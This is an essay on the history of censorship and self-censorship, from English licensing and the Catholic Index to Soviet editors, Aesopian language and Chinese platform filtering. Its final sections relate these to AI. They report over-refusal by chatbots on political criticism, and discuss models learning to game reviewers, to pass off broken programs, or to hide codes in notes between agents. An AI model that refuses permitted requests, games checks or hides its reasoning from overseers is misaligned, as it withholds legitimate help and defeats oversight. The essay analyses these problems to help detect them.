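An understaffed authority could deter thousands of authors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 authors each have a risky passage they would like to publish. The authority can punish 100 people a year, and an author loses 50 times as much from being punished as they gain from publishing the passage. If all 10,000 publish, each faces a 1 percent chance of punishment. The expected loss is half the gain, so publishing is worthwhile. If only 1,000 publish, the chance rises to 10 percent and the expected loss to five times the gain, so it makes sense to leave the passage out.

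Let K be the number of people the authority can punish, D the number who defy it, C the cost of punishment and B the value of the passage. An author does better to keep quiet when (K/D) × C > B, which rearranges to

D < K × C/B.

The tipping point in the example is 5,000 authors (100 × 50). If fewer publish, each has a reason to stop, and if more do, each cautious author has a reason to publish too. The same staff can therefore face near silence or open defiance, depending on what authors expect one another to do.

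This would explain why an authority hides its staff shortages. Palmer notes that the Roman Inquisition publicly claimed to have everything under control while it printed manuals to help its own inquisitors bluff about what their Spanish counterparts were doing. If authors in the example believed the authority could punish 250 people, the tipping point would rise to 12,500, which is more than the total number of authors.

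The model treats all authors alike, although some care more about a passage than about their safety. It also holds B fixed, but a public ban can raise it. Robertson (2009), in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, quotes a Kent gentleman on a book of Sir Edward Dering's speeches, which the House of Commons ordered to be burned in 1642. The gentleman said he could have bought the book for 14 pence the night before the order, but could not get it for a crown (60 pence) afterwards.

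### Deletion that users cannot see

Palmer argues that censors generally advertise their work, because hidden censorship frightens nobody. Even a blocked web page that never finishes loading can frighten people if they know why it hangs, and then any slow page may make them anxious.

Chinese platforms have instead moved toward hiding their censorship. By 2012 Weibo had begun hiding posts that contained banned keywords while showing them to their authors as if they had gone through. In 2016 WeChat stopped telling users when it had blocked a message, and some search engines removed the notice that results were missing. By 2023, Batke and Edelson report, many popular sites for search, video and shopping censored covertly. Earlier, in 2006, Google had launched a censored Chinese search page that told users it was withholding some results. The notice annoyed Beijing, which suggests that visibility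 does not always help the censor.

A user who believes that a hidden post is public has no reason to write more carefully next time. Hiding has other advantages. The user does not try again in different words, has less reason to leave for a rival platform, and cannot draw attention to the deletion the way the Commons drew attention to Dering's book. Palmer's argument could still hold in a weaker form, since users who know that platforms hide posts may suspect it whenever nobody replies, though being ignored is much less frightening than being arrested.

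Chinese platforms still report some users to the authorities. A study by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, which Batke and Edelson cite, found that the user's influence and the spread of the post mattered more than its content. Palmer would expect a regime to single out roughly these influential users. The Chinese system may therefore pressure a few prominent people while quietly removing everyone else's posts, a combination that Palmer's general rule does not predict.

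### English printing before and after 1695

The end of licensing in England looks like a natural test of how much authors had been holding back. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie thought they had held back very little. He searched official and guild records for 1641 to 1700 and found about 400 suspect items, or 0.4 percent of the trade's output, few of which led to a charge. Robertson searched more records and counted at least 2,500 suspect titles and editions, about 2.75 percent of output. He also objected that counting the books officials pursued cannot show how many books authors were afraid to write. In 1639 Sir Henry Wotton, who lodged near the court of Star Chamber, told his nephew that "my pen shakes in my hand".

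Robertson therefore compared total output with and without licensing. His figures exclude newspapers and other periodicals.

| Years | Licensing Act | Average titles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1662–1679 | In force | 992 |
| 1691–1694 | In force | 1,536 |
| 1695–1700 | Lapsed in 1695 | 1,896 |

Output nearly doubled between the first period and the last, but 60 percent of the increase (544 of 904 titles) had come by 1691–1694, when the act was still in force. Robertson attributes much of the high output of those years to the revolution of 1688–89, which replaced the king and gave people more to argue about. After the act lapsed, output rose by another 23 percent.

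Even that smaller rise has another explanation. The lapse also ended the legal limit on the number of printers, and London went from about 45 printing houses in 1695 to nearly 70 ten years later. More presses would have produced more books even if authors had become no bolder. A count of titles also cannot show whether an author dropped a chapter from a published book.

Comparing subjects would be a better test, because a shortage of presses holds back cookery books as well as attacks on the Church, whereas fear should mainly reduce the attacks. Robertson reports that the number of deist tracts, which based religion on reason and not revelation, rose after the Toleration Act of 1689 and more sharply after 1695. Newspapers on current affairs also multiplied. Both changes fit his argument that licensing had deterred authors, but he does not give counts by subject, which would show the size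 of the effect.

### Printing authors on the Catholic Index

Economists have made that kind of comparison for the Catholic Church's lists of forbidden books. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, matched 2,118 listed authors with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. Nearly 96,000 of the editions, or 13.5 percent, were by authors the Church listed at some point.

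They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose, with invented figures, that printers near Paris went from 100 editions of listed authors per decade to 40, while editions of other authors rose from 100 to 120. Listed authors would then have fallen to a third of the level that the other group's growth would predict. In simplified form, the regression is

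editions = β × (listed author × after the list) + author effect + city effect + decade effect.

The three effects control for lasting differences in popularity between authors, differences between cities, and the general growth of printing. β measures how much the output of listed authors changed after the list appeared, relative to that of other authors. For each list, the study covered cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued it, for about three decades before and after.

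After the University of Paris issued its list in 1544, the number of books by listed authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to books by others. The fall was large given that, as Becker and colleagues note, many forbidden authors and their printers escaped punishment. This suggests that printers avoided listed names before any raid, which would be intermediary censorship, but the fall also includes books that officials stopped directly. The Paris lists also moved some printing to Lyon and other provincial towns, and the study found that lists had much less effect outside the jurisdiction that issued them.

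The comparison group can also bias the estimate. If authors who were not on the list became more cautious too, their output would also fall, and the method would underestimate the list's total effect. If printers used their idle presses for books by permitted authors, the method would overestimate how much printing the list had prevented. The study also measures the effect on authors who were already established, and leaves out people who never wrote a forbidden book.

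### Italian scholars and a model without fear

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to estimate that missing part. They compiled data on scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, and checked whether the Church had banned any of them. In 1470–1539, the median published scholar had 93 publications in Italy and 53 in Europe as a whole. By 1680–1749, the medians were 27 in Italy and 51 in Europe.

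In the sixteenth century, the scholars whom the Church censored had published much more than other scholars. This gap later shrank, and the Church censored a smaller share of authors. The best scholars may have moved to safe subjects, or the Church may have changed its policy. The data alone cannot separate these two explanations.

They therefore built a formal model in which each book is either conformist or revolutionary and has a level of quality. New authors draw ideas at random from the previous generation's books and keep the best one they find. Printers then choose which kind to print, and are less likely to choose a revolutionary book if it is worse than the conformist alternative. The Church can pay a fixed cost to set up a censorship system, which removes a given share of revolutionary books. This leaves the next generation with fewer good revolutionary ideas to build on, so more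 people turn to conformist work, and the generation after that has fewer still.

In the model, censoring an estimated 18 percent of revolutionary books reduces the share of revolutionary authors from 52 percent in 1470–1550 to 29 percent in 1680–1750. A much cruder calculation shows how the effect can accumulate. If each generation copied its predecessors in proportion to the books that survived, the ratio of revolutionary to conformist authors would fall by 18 percent each generation. Starting at 52 percent, the revolutionary share would reach 29 percent after five generations. The exact match with the model is a coincidence, but the model's gradual decline works in a similar way.

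Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the average log publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher without censorship. The figure refers to a logarithm, so it does not mean 43 percent more books. About half of the effect comes from the loss of banned books and half from talented people moving to permitted work. Italy's economic decline explains about a quarter as much as censorship does. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how ideas spread, so they are less certain than the fall in printing after the Paris list.

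In the main model, a scholar may sincerely prefer a conformist subject because the best available books are about it. Fear of the Inquisition appears only in an additional check, where it makes authors and printers hold back. Palmer's argument concerns people who know what they are leaving out, but a field can also narrow because its members never come across the alternatives.

### Inside the publishing house

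An editor usually stood between the author and the state censor. *“Formative Censorship” within “Sovetskii Pisatel’” Publishing House (1934-1940)* (Mizernaia, 2025) uses the archives of a leading Soviet publisher of fiction to examine what happened to manuscripts before and alongside Glavlit's review. Mizernaia uses "formative censorship" to mean changes that helped a book get published, as opposed to bans.

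The house had six directors in its first five years. It lost the first, Fyodor Levin, in 1935 because he had protected employees whom the party accused of being Trotskyists. Yakov Rudoy, who took over in 1938, asked editors for written promises that nothing would happen to their authors in the near future. One editor told a meeting that no insurance company offered such a policy. Under Rudoy the house lost more than 500,000 roubles in a year, and over half of that year's contracts ran late. His successor, Georgiy Yartsev, lasted ten years but lost the post in 1948 over several books, including a collection of Anna Akhmatova's poems that the house had published eight years earlier. Directors could not have reliably judged a book's risk if the penalty depended on the politics of the next decade.

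A manuscript could receive up to seven reviews, which often contradicted one another. The most common compromise was to look for ordinary texts that nobody could object to, although the author's reputation and the subject mattered more. Staff complained that "grey" books, published only to fulfil the plan, were consuming the publishing house. Repeated review favours such books. If one objection were enough to stop a manuscript, and each of seven reviewers independently had a 20 percent chance of objecting, it would survive 21 percent of the time. A blander manuscript with a 2 percent chance of objection from each reviewer would survive 87 percent of the time. The house had no such rule, but an editor who expected several reviews had reason to prefer the blander manuscript.

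Even people who wanted bold writing backed away from publishing it once they saw it. In January 1939 Alexander Fadeyev, a leader of the Writers' Union, urged the editors of a new *Moscow Almanac* to avoid respectable topics and look for sharp, courageous writing. After reading the first layout, he told them to remove work by Akhmatova and the satirist Mikhail Zoshchenko, a piece by Hemingway and several poems, and they did. The following year the police arrested a co-author of a novel that Fadeyev had let through, and the publisher cancelled its contract for the book.

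Editors also added material. In 1940 the folklorist Viktor Sidelnikov submitted a collection of *chastushki*, short comic folk verses. One reviewer objected to verses about laziness and love affairs, and asked why there were none about Marshal Voroshilov. The other, the poet Alexey Surkov, thought too many of the verses already read like newspaper slogans. The published book omitted the verses the first reviewer disliked and included four new ones about Voroshilov. In response to Surkov, the introduction included a paragraph on how class enemies had exploited the form. Both the additions and the omissions would have misled anyone who used the book to learn what villagers sang.

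East Germany relied on rewards too. According to Prospect's *Censors at Work*, a review of Darnton's book, the state could offer a cooperative author travel, access to West German newspapers, membership of the official writers' union, and a car or a flat. An author with these privileges could lose a lot without going to prison, which helps explain why the East Berlin office rejected so few manuscripts.

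Such habits can outlast the system that produced them. According to a study in the issue that *Approve, Ban or Enforce Compliance* introduces, the novelist Sergei Dovlatov kept using the euphemisms he had learned in the Soviet Union after he emigrated. By then evasion was part of his style rather than a way to avoid punishment.

### The Soviet film shortage of 1948 to 1952

Soviet studios released 24 feature films in 1945 and 22 in 1948, but only 12 in 1949 and nine in 1951. Knight (2018), in *Nelli Morozova on Censors, Censorship and the Soviet Film Famine, 1948-52*, compared archival records with the memoirs of a studio editor and found that much of the decline was official policy. The figures alone could be mistaken for the result of extreme self-censorship.

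In June 1948 the party leadership decided that studios should make only "masterpieces". Stalin had complained about the draft plan and said that four or five outstanding films a year would be enough. The new plan cancelled ten films already in development, four of which had begun filming. The number of films released in 1948 and 1949 also differed by ten, but not all the cancelled films would have come out in 1949, and the leadership later reinstated at least one, a comedy about a Georgian tea farm.

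Censorship had become much stricter before then. By the middle of 1947 a film had to pass 12 to 14 stages of review, compared with nine the year before. The minister tried to abolish the stages inside the studios, but the studios kept checking scripts unofficially to protect themselves. They commissioned 63 screenplays that year and sent 25 to the ministry, which approved ten. Few writers could make a living, because they received only a quarter of their fee in advance and most of the rest depended on approval. By 1946 only seven of 80 graduates of the main screenwriting course were working as screenwriters. Like the Italian scholars in the model, talented people moved to other work, including Nelli Morozova, the editor who wrote the memoirs, and the scripts they would have written don't appear in any record of bans.

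The June decision best explains why releases suddenly halved, since they had held steady while reviews multiplied. But films took two or three years to make, so some effects of the earlier rejections may have arrived late. Censorship better explains why studios released about 11 films a year when the new goal was roughly 25, and why they retreated to films about Stalin's exploits, cheerful collective farms and the lives of great men. This is also uncertain, because the studios had missed a much higher target before 1948. In 1953, the year Stalin died, they released 30 films. They evidently still had the capacity to make films, though some of the 30 may have been waiting for approval.

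A regulator who saw only the release figures could easily blame cautious filmmakers for a limit that the leadership had imposed. The same mistake is possible with AI. If a model rarely writes about a subject, the developer may have forbidden that subject, or training may have made the model avoid it without a rule.

### Whether AI models censor themselves

A model that declines a harmless request resembles an author who drops a risky chapter, but it declines because of its training, not from fear of punishment. If raters consistently preferred refusals to risky answers, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that look similar to risky ones. Publicly punishing one model would not frighten another, though it might frighten the other model's developer into changing the training.

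Some other historical mechanisms fit AI better than fear does. A model learns from existing text, so if censorship has made criticism of a government scarce, the model has less of it to learn from, just as an Italian scholar had fewer revolutionary books to read. Several layers of raters and graders may favour the answer that nobody objects to, as seven reviewers favoured the grey book. Models also learn from text about laws and punishments, so they may reproduce a rule their developer never chose.

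The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a pattern that any of these could explain. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked them for flyers and poems criticizing the leaders and governments of various countries, which it grouped by Freedom House rating. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent of those about countries that restrict it. The requests came from an address in Australia and went mainly to servers in the United States, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the person asking.

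When the board asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the king of Thailand, it replied that it could not produce content that broke the country's law against insulting the monarch. Other models refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles. These refusals look like over-refusal, since a rule covering all named leaders would have stopped those flyers too. But the stated reasons are poor evidence of the cause because, as the board warns, a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be plausible but wrong.

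Some refusals may reflect concern for the user. A protest flyer can put its author in much greater danger in Bangkok than in London, and Claude Opus 4 mentioned possible risks to individuals when it refused one request. Such concern could justify a warning, but it hardly justifies refusing a poem to someone in Australia. The Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause, but lists deliberate restrictions, biased training data and interactions between training methods as possibilities. Its study used a small number of prompts. Models also change quickly, and newer ones have since replaced some of those it tested. The study is good evidence that the difference existed in the first half of 2026, but weak evidence about any particular current model.

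Historians of censorship cannot observe what Descartes would have written if Galileo had never been tried, but a tester can send a model the same request a hundred times, changing only the name of the country, and count the refusals. Developers can also run this test on versions from before and after each change in training to find out which change caused a refusal.

Besides training models on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, developers have tried to reduce over-refusal by changing what they reward. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved away from training the model to either answer fully or refuse. It began rewarding the most helpful answer within its safety rules, which can be partial or general.

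This should reduce refusals, but it may also make omissions harder to notice. Users know that something is missing when a model refuses, and they can try another, but they may take a bland answer for the whole story, like a Weibo user who thinks that others can read a post that has been hidden. When the Oversight Board asked models for opinions on governments, refusal rates did not differ significantly between permissive and restrictive countries. However, the models were more likely to advise against protesting when the government was restrictive, often because of the legal and physical danger. Counting only refusals would have missed this difference, so testers also need to compare the content of the answers, for instance by checking whether a model lists as many documented abuses for one government as for another with a similar record.

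## Coded language and how reviewers respond to it

Authors who expect a censor to object can stay silent or express the forbidden idea in words that readers will understand and the censor may not. Roger L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press in Restoration England, thought the law itself caused this. In a passage that Robertson quotes, he remarked that people who write in fear of a law "are forc'd to cover their Meaning under Ambiguities ...". This did not worry him much, because he thought hints endangered the libeller more than the public, and that books in a plain, popular style did more harm because they reached more people. On that view, a censor gains something even when coded writing gets past him, because the author has given up part of the audience.

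In 1651 the royalist poet Thomas Stanley joked about coded language. In his commentary on the Greek poet Anacreon, two men sit under a tree and one praises the grasshoppers, whose song no one censures. His friend asks why he sounds so timid, as if there were an Act against praising grasshoppers. The first man answers that the insects may sing while people may not even whisper their thoughts. An attentive licenser could have understood the passage, so Stanley can't have relied on secrecy alone.

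### Tolerance or inefficiency

In *Censorship and Interpretation*, the literary scholar Annabel Patterson argued that English writers and the state had struck a "cultural bargain". The state generally tolerated political criticism if the writer made it artfully, and writers used deliberate ambiguity to stay within the terms. If she is right, in many cases where the authorities seem to have missed criticism, they understood it and let it pass.

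Robertson replies that inefficiency explains far more of these cases than tolerance does. The two scholars disagree most clearly about *A Game at Chess*, a play by Thomas Middleton that opened in London in 1624. It attacked Spain openly and, by implication, King James's recent policy of friendship with the country. It played to packed houses for almost two weeks. Patterson took the long run as a sign that James had allowed the play until the Spanish ambassador protested. Robertson points out that James was not in London, first heard of the play from the ambassador, and then suppressed it.

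Robertson has the better argument about the king, since James could not tolerate a play he did not know about. But the king's absence does not explain why nobody else stopped it. Officials in the capital could hardly have overlooked a theatre that was full every day, and they may have approved of the play, feared the crowd, or been slow to act. Robertson's wider evidence is stronger. In the 1640s Parliament issued more measures against "licentious" printing than the authorities did in any other period of English history. He attributes their limited success to the war Parliament was fighting, which left it short of resources.

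English defamation law had a rule called *mitior sensus*, "the milder sense", under which a court should prefer the innocent reading of an ambiguous statement. The scholar Debora Shuger, who sides with Patterson, treats this as the general practice. Robertson notes that Edward Coke, the judge who explained the rule, also approved of the trial of Lewis Pickering, whose verses had attacked an archbishop in roundabout descriptions that never named him. Later in the century, judges and jurors convicted Richard Baxter of seditious libel and Algernon Sidney of treason by inferring unstated meanings from their writing. Ambiguity was therefore an unreliable defence, though how often it worked is harder to say, because trial records leave out writers who were never prosecuted.

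### A Russian poem about a French massacre

Russians have called this kind of writing "Aesopian language" since the 1860s, after the fable writer Aesop. *On the Beneficence of Censorship* (1984) is the fullest account of how it works. It is by Loseff, who had written this way himself before he left the Soviet Union. He distinguishes screens, which hide the forbidden meaning, from markers, which alert the reader to it.

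His main example is "Saint Bartholomew's Night", a poem by Bella Akhmadulina. On its surface, the poem is about the massacre of the Huguenots, who were French Protestants, in August 1572. The speaker thinks about a baby born close to the killing, whose first breath is air taken from the dead. The hangman and his victim both corrupt the sleeping child. The poem ends by calling the massacre a trifle, a mere thirty thousand Huguenots.

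The French setting is the screen, which lets a censor take the poem for a reflection on religious violence under a foreign king four centuries earlier. The markers are small oddities in the wording. Akhmadulina calls the dead "executed", although the killers of 1572 slaughtered most of their victims without a formal sentence, whereas Stalin's state executed most of its victims. Her word for a cut throat is unusual and has legal overtones in Russian. She addresses her readers as "good people", which is both an ordinary appeal and a traditional cry for help. In the last line, thirty thousand deaths are a trifle only in comparison with a far larger number that Soviet readers would have known. The title names the French event but can also suggest other mass killings.

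Akhmadulina mentioned only things that could have existed in sixteenth-century France, not labour camps or the three-man panels that passed sentence under Stalin. Each word therefore has an innocent explanation, and a censor who objected would have had to spell out the accusation against the Soviet state himself. According to Loseff, the hidden message is that people born into a society built on coercion and injustice are destined for moral corruption.

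A marker can also lie outside the body of the text. Loseff borrows an example from the critic Chukovsky, a short poem in which Nikolai Nekrasov tells his country that he will die without seeing it free. The date under the poem is 1861, the year the government emancipated the serfs and the liberal press celebrated the coming of freedom. With that date, the poem implied that the reform had freed nobody. If Nekrasov had dated it a year earlier, it would have been an ordinary patriotic lament.

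To explain how such messages got through, Loseff borrows from information theory, where noise means anything that interferes with a message. In simplified form, the censor receives

text = permitted content + forbidden content + noise.

Censors cut forbidden content but leave clumsy or irrelevant writing alone, because judging style is a critic's job. An author's best chance is therefore to make the forbidden content look like bad writing. Arkady Belinkov did this throughout *Yury Tynyanov*, nominally a study of a Soviet novelist and scholar but really an essay on despotic power. Its style was too chatty for literary history, and readers took this as a signal of hidden meaning. The censors apparently saw only a lapse in style and passed two editions. Belinkov even insulted Mikhail Sholokhov, the regime's favourite novelist, without naming him, in terms so obscure that the censors did not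 recognize him.

French royal censors, who also judged style, would have been harder to fool in this particular way.

All of these devices depend on what readers already know. Someone who has never heard of Stalin's terror will think Akhmadulina's poem is only about France. Loseff concludes that Aesopian writing conveys no new information, and that readers valued it as a celebration of art outwitting the state. The first claim seems too strong, because a reader could know about the terror without having thought that it also corrupted the children who survived it. But allusion is better at conveying a judgment than a fact. A writer could not have used it to tell readers how many tractors a collective farm had, so it was much less useful for evading Glavlit's list of secret facts than for evading the ban on hostile opinions.

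Loseff's examples can't show how often writers fooled the censors. To avoid helping the censors, he left out writers still living in the Soviet Union unless they had recanted or the authorities had already denounced them, so his examples under-represent codes that nobody had exposed. Some censors may also have understood a poem and passed it anyway, which would be a Soviet version of Patterson's bargain.

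### Catching a disguise

A simpler trick was to give a book a misleading title. The French geologist Guettard received an attack on financiers and the clergy under a title about poor soils, though it should have gone to one of the lawyers who handled public administration. He had help seeing through the title. In the report that Cerf quotes, Guettard says the printer had admitted to him that a censor who knew more about the king's finances could not approve the book. He added that publication would do no good because the author complained of abuses without offering any remedy.

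The false title was a screen that hardly needed a marker, because the second part of the text made the attack in plain French. A censor who read to the end would have found it, but could have read every word of Akhmadulina's poem and still seen only Huguenots. The printer's admission also suggests that any disguise is vulnerable if several people must know about it.

Censors sometimes removed a double meaning that the author had probably not intended. In a logic textbook by the abbé Hauchecorne, a censor named Davagon found a sentence that, read strictly by its grammar, meant that the body caused outward differences between souls. He rewrote it to say that a peasant and a king's son differ outwardly only in their bodies. He explained that the change would keep the author from being suspected of materialism, the doctrine that only matter exists. The correction took a few words, and Davagon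 did not accuse anyone.

### When every detail must mean something

Soviet officials treated ambiguity much more severely. By the 1930s open dissent had practically vanished from print, and eliminating double meanings became an important secondary aim of censorship, according to *Abolishing Ambiguity* (Plamper, 2001). Stalin reportedly dismissed Andrei Platonov's story *Doubting Makar* as "an ambiguous work", and the critic Leopold Averbakh wrote of it that "our era does not tolerate any ambiguity". Yet socialist realism, the official doctrine for literature, was notoriously vague.

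This greatly widens the reviewer's task, because he must ask not only whether a text makes a forbidden statement but also whether anyone could find one in it. Loseff opens his book with a comic example from Gogol's story "The Nose", in which a newspaper clerk refuses a harmless advertisement because the previous week's notice about a runaway black poodle had turned out to be a libel on the treasurer of some institution.

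*Virtual Reality* (Waschik, 2010) describes a 1934 party decree meant to keep "accidental material" out of newsreels. Ideally, every detail in a newspaper or documentary film would carry a symbolic message. But officials who assume that every detail is deliberate will look for someone to blame whenever a detail looks wrong.

On 21 April 1937 the Kyiv newspaper *Communist* printed a photograph of a heating plant with some trees behind it. Someone saw Trotsky's profile in the branches. As RFE/RL recounts from the secret police files, the police arrested the photographer, Vsevolod Skamandr, and the retoucher, Vladimir Tsetnarovsky, and asked a forensic institute to examine the negative and the print. The experts found the negative unaltered but thought the retouching had strengthened the likeness. Under interrogation, Tsetnarovsky kept saying he had never seen a face there. At his trial in February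 1938, his lawyer produced a Polish-language Soviet newspaper that had run the same picture without the retouching. The "face" in that version was virtually identical, and nobody had investigated that paper.

Checking a second newspaper was an excellent test that took little effort, but Tsetnarovsky had spent nearly a year in custody before a court heard the result. He went free but lost his job. The police had also cleared Skamandr over the picture, but while questioning him they learned that he had changed his surname and that his brother had been arrested as a spy. Skamandr "confessed" to spying too, and they executed him in November 1937.

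Two years earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *No More Extremist Toys for Russian Children* (2015), the secret police reported to Stalin that a factory had made 120,000 buttons bearing swastikas in three months. The buttons were ordinary leather ones whose stitching looked vaguely like a swastika from a certain angle. The police treated the design as sabotage, partly because the engineer who had approved it was German.

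The secret police, not Glavlit, pursued both cases. People remember such cases because they are grotesque, so we can't tell from them how often censors made similar mistakes. But simple arithmetic shows why searching for hidden signs produces them. If each issue of a daily paper contains 1,000 visible details, and each detail has a one in 10,000 chance of accidentally resembling something forbidden, the chance that an issue contains at least one such resemblance is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent. A completely loyal paper with 300 issues a year would produce about 29 suspicious ones, and more with each new enemy whose face or name reviewers must look for.

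Readers can be as suspicious as reviewers. *Stars in Saturn*, an article on hidden meanings in Russia and the Soviet Union, argues that Aesopian language became so common in the late Soviet period that people found unintended allegories even in spy thrillers by Vasilii Ardamatskii, a thoroughly loyal writer. This makes a false alarm harder to define. If thousands of readers see an insult to the government in a patriotic novel, a censor who removes the passage has correctly judged how people read it, even though the author meant no insult.

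The article also mentions a girl arrested in present-day Russia for holding up a blank sheet of paper. Everyone understood it as a protest against the war. With no words to read, the police could only have acted on what they and the onlookers already knew.

### Homophones on Chinese platforms

There are few measurements of how long a code works. One comes from China, where many written characters share a pronunciation. Batke and Edelson report that as late as 2015, posts that replaced sensitive words with homophones stayed online three times longer than similar posts without the disguise. By 2021, Baidu, the search company, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, had begun checking for homophones, and the technique had lost most of its value.

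For a time, users wrote *zhèngfǔ*, "government", with characters that mean "totally rotten". In Loseff's terms, this spelling was both a screen, because it kept the official word out of the post, and a marker, because it added an insult that only a person reading the characters would notice. Platforms later banned the substitute. Blocking every word with that sound would also have stopped posts that used the normal word for the government, so a homophone check needs evidence from context to avoid many false alarms. Platforms already use context for other terms. A worker at a search engine explained that "concentration camp" was not sensitive unless "Xinjiang" appeared with it.

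Lasting three times longer is a real but limited gain for a disguised post. In the Weibo study from 2013, 30 percent of deletions came within half an hour. If disguise had tripled the life of those posts, they would have lasted up to an hour and a half. That could be long enough for a rumour to spread, but it is far too short for a lasting archive. The later claim is also less exact than the earlier one, because it rests on what two companies checked for, not on a new measurement of how long disguised posts survived.

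### Whether the code always wins

Loseff thought that writers always stay ahead of the censor. A device changes its appearance every time someone uses it, he reasoned, so learning about old examples hardly helps with new ones. The Chinese homophones are a counterexample. They all relied on words sounding the same, so once the companies had programmed a check for that, they no longer had to learn each new spelling separately.

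A code also becomes more useful as more readers understand it, but each of them may reveal it to the reviewer. Suppose each reader independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, by carelessness or on purpose. The chance that the reviewer still does not know the code after n readers is 0.999^n, which is about 90 percent for 100 readers, 37 percent for 1,000, and one in 22,000 for 10,000. A code that a circle of friends can keep secret for years will therefore soon reach the reviewer if a mass movement uses it.

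Knowing the code is not always enough. A Soviet censor who discovered what Belinkov had done could block a third edition, but readers already had the first two. A platform can search its stored posts for a newly discovered term and delete the old ones along with the new. Print therefore gave writers an advantage they lack on platforms, because a printed code had to fool the reviewer only once. A reviewer can also defeat coded language at almost any time by banning everything that might be ambiguous, if he is willing to treat ordinary writers as the police treated Tsetnarovsky.

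### A producer with no readers to reach

Training an AI model against a reviewer can teach it to hide what the reviewer looks for. Rewarding outputs that pass review equally favours those with no fault and those with a fault the reviewer overlooks. The Soviet system similarly let through dissent that its censors mistook for bad style. Loseff's account suggests paying attention to whatever a reviewer treats as someone else's responsibility. If one grading model checks only for harm and another only for quality, the first may ignore a strange, irrelevant passage and the second may count it as a minor flaw, so somebody should look at the two verdicts together.

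The Soviet cases also show the risk of the opposite mistake, treating every oddity as concealment. A developer who penalized every odd output would punish many innocent ones and might train the model to write the kind of grey text that Soviet editors complained about. It would be better to make a comparison, as the lawyer did in the Trotsky case, and check whether the same odd feature appears in outputs from a model that never trained against the reviewer. If it does, that training probably did not cause it.

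But the comparison fails in one important respect, because a model, unlike Akhmadulina, has no readers it must reach. She needed markers because a protest that nobody recognized would have been useless to her. Those markers gave an alert censor something to find, and her readers could have given her away. If a model learns to write programs that appear to finish a task but do not, the fault is not a message, so it needs no marker and has no readers who might reveal it. This is closer to the false title on Guettard's manuscript than to Aesopian verse. Searching the text for hints would waste the reviewer's time, but running the program on new cases, like reading the manuscript to the end, could expose the problem.

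When an AI agent leaves notes for another agent, or for a later stage of its own work, the notes must make sense to the model that reads them, so a code would again need a shared convention. A developer can test for a code by having a separate program restate the notes in plain words before passing them on. If the agent using the notes then does noticeably worse, the restatement lost something that was in the original wording. It may have been only a useful technical detail, so the developer would still have to find out what it was.

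## Handing review to machines

Software isn't limited by human reading time, but it is less clear whether it judges well enough to replace people. Chinese internet companies have combined filters with human censors since the early 2000s, so their experience can help answer that question.

### Keywords, classifiers and people

Chinese platforms usually review in stages, starting with the check that takes the fewest resources. Software compares each post with a list of banned words and with combinations of words that are harmless separately. The consequences of a match vary. Batke and Edelson cite a 2023 study of search engines in which some combinations returned no results and others returned only results from approved sources. Classifiers then score what a word list can't settle, including images, sound and video. In a filing for 2020 with the American securities regulator, the livestreaming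 company Huya described software that flagged suspicious streams and sent identifying details to a manual screening team.

Baidu sells a similar arrangement to other companies. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes two of Baidu's products. One estimates how likely an item is to break the rules and, depending on the result, blocks it, limits its spread or holds it for a person to review. The other sorts items into a high-risk queue and a standard queue for human reviewers, who handle satire, coded speech and anything that depends on context. The reviewers' verdicts then become training data for the software.

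The search-engine worker who described inspecting more than 10,000 items a day uses the pseudonym Chen Lijia, and ChinaFile published his 2024 interview in English. Keyword filters block a great deal of content that he and his colleagues never see. When he notices a new coded phrase in what remains, he reports it, and the company adds it to the filter. One example was "dan fried rice", which replaces the character for "egg" with another that sounds the same. It mocks the death of Mao Zedong's son, who according to internet lore gave away his position in the Korean War by cooking egg fried rice.

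Chen's company normally reviews posts after they appear. Around 4 June, the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, it reviews them before they appear, and the staff work overtime and overnight shifts. They delete even comments that praise the army for restoring order, because the aim is to make people forget the event. Deleting comments regardless of the opinion they express suits software well, because a filter needs to recognize only their subject.

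### Whether software replaced the reviewers

The best evidence on hiring comes from the Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025), the study of job advertisements that Batke and Edelson cited. Its academic version started with nearly all the advertisements on several major Chinese job sites from 2015 to 2022. People coded a sample of 10,000 by hand, and a classifier sorted advertisements by whether the job involved full-time censorship, part-time censorship or none. The study counts more than 1.73 million censorship-related advertisements, though the classifier identified only about 560,000 with high confidence.

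The anonymous author found no evidence that company patents, updates to censorship software or breakthroughs in text and image analysis significantly affected hiring. The author also could not show that companies hired more censors after the internet regulator punished them. Demand seemed to depend on the product. Short-video and livestreaming companies recruited the most, since video is the hardest material to moderate. At the start of the period, most advertisements added censorship to another job, such as editing a website, but by 2018 most were for full-time censors.

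This finding has limits. A company may advertise one vacancy several times or fill many vacancies through one advertisement. Better software may also have reduced the work per post while the number of posts grew. By the load formula, a filter that clears nine posts in ten leaves the staff as busy as before if the number of posts grows tenfold. The data end in 2022, when chatbots based on large language models had just reached the public. The author expected that such models could disrupt the market once they became cheaper than manual labour.

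Chinese companies were still hiring reviewers in 2025. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from that year. The advertisements most often offered reviewers 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840) and asked for qualities such as "political acumen". Many employers also expected reviewers to improve the software by reporting what it had missed or wrongly flagged. The managers who organized this feedback typically earned 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. The sample shows how the job has changed, but not whether more or fewer people do it.

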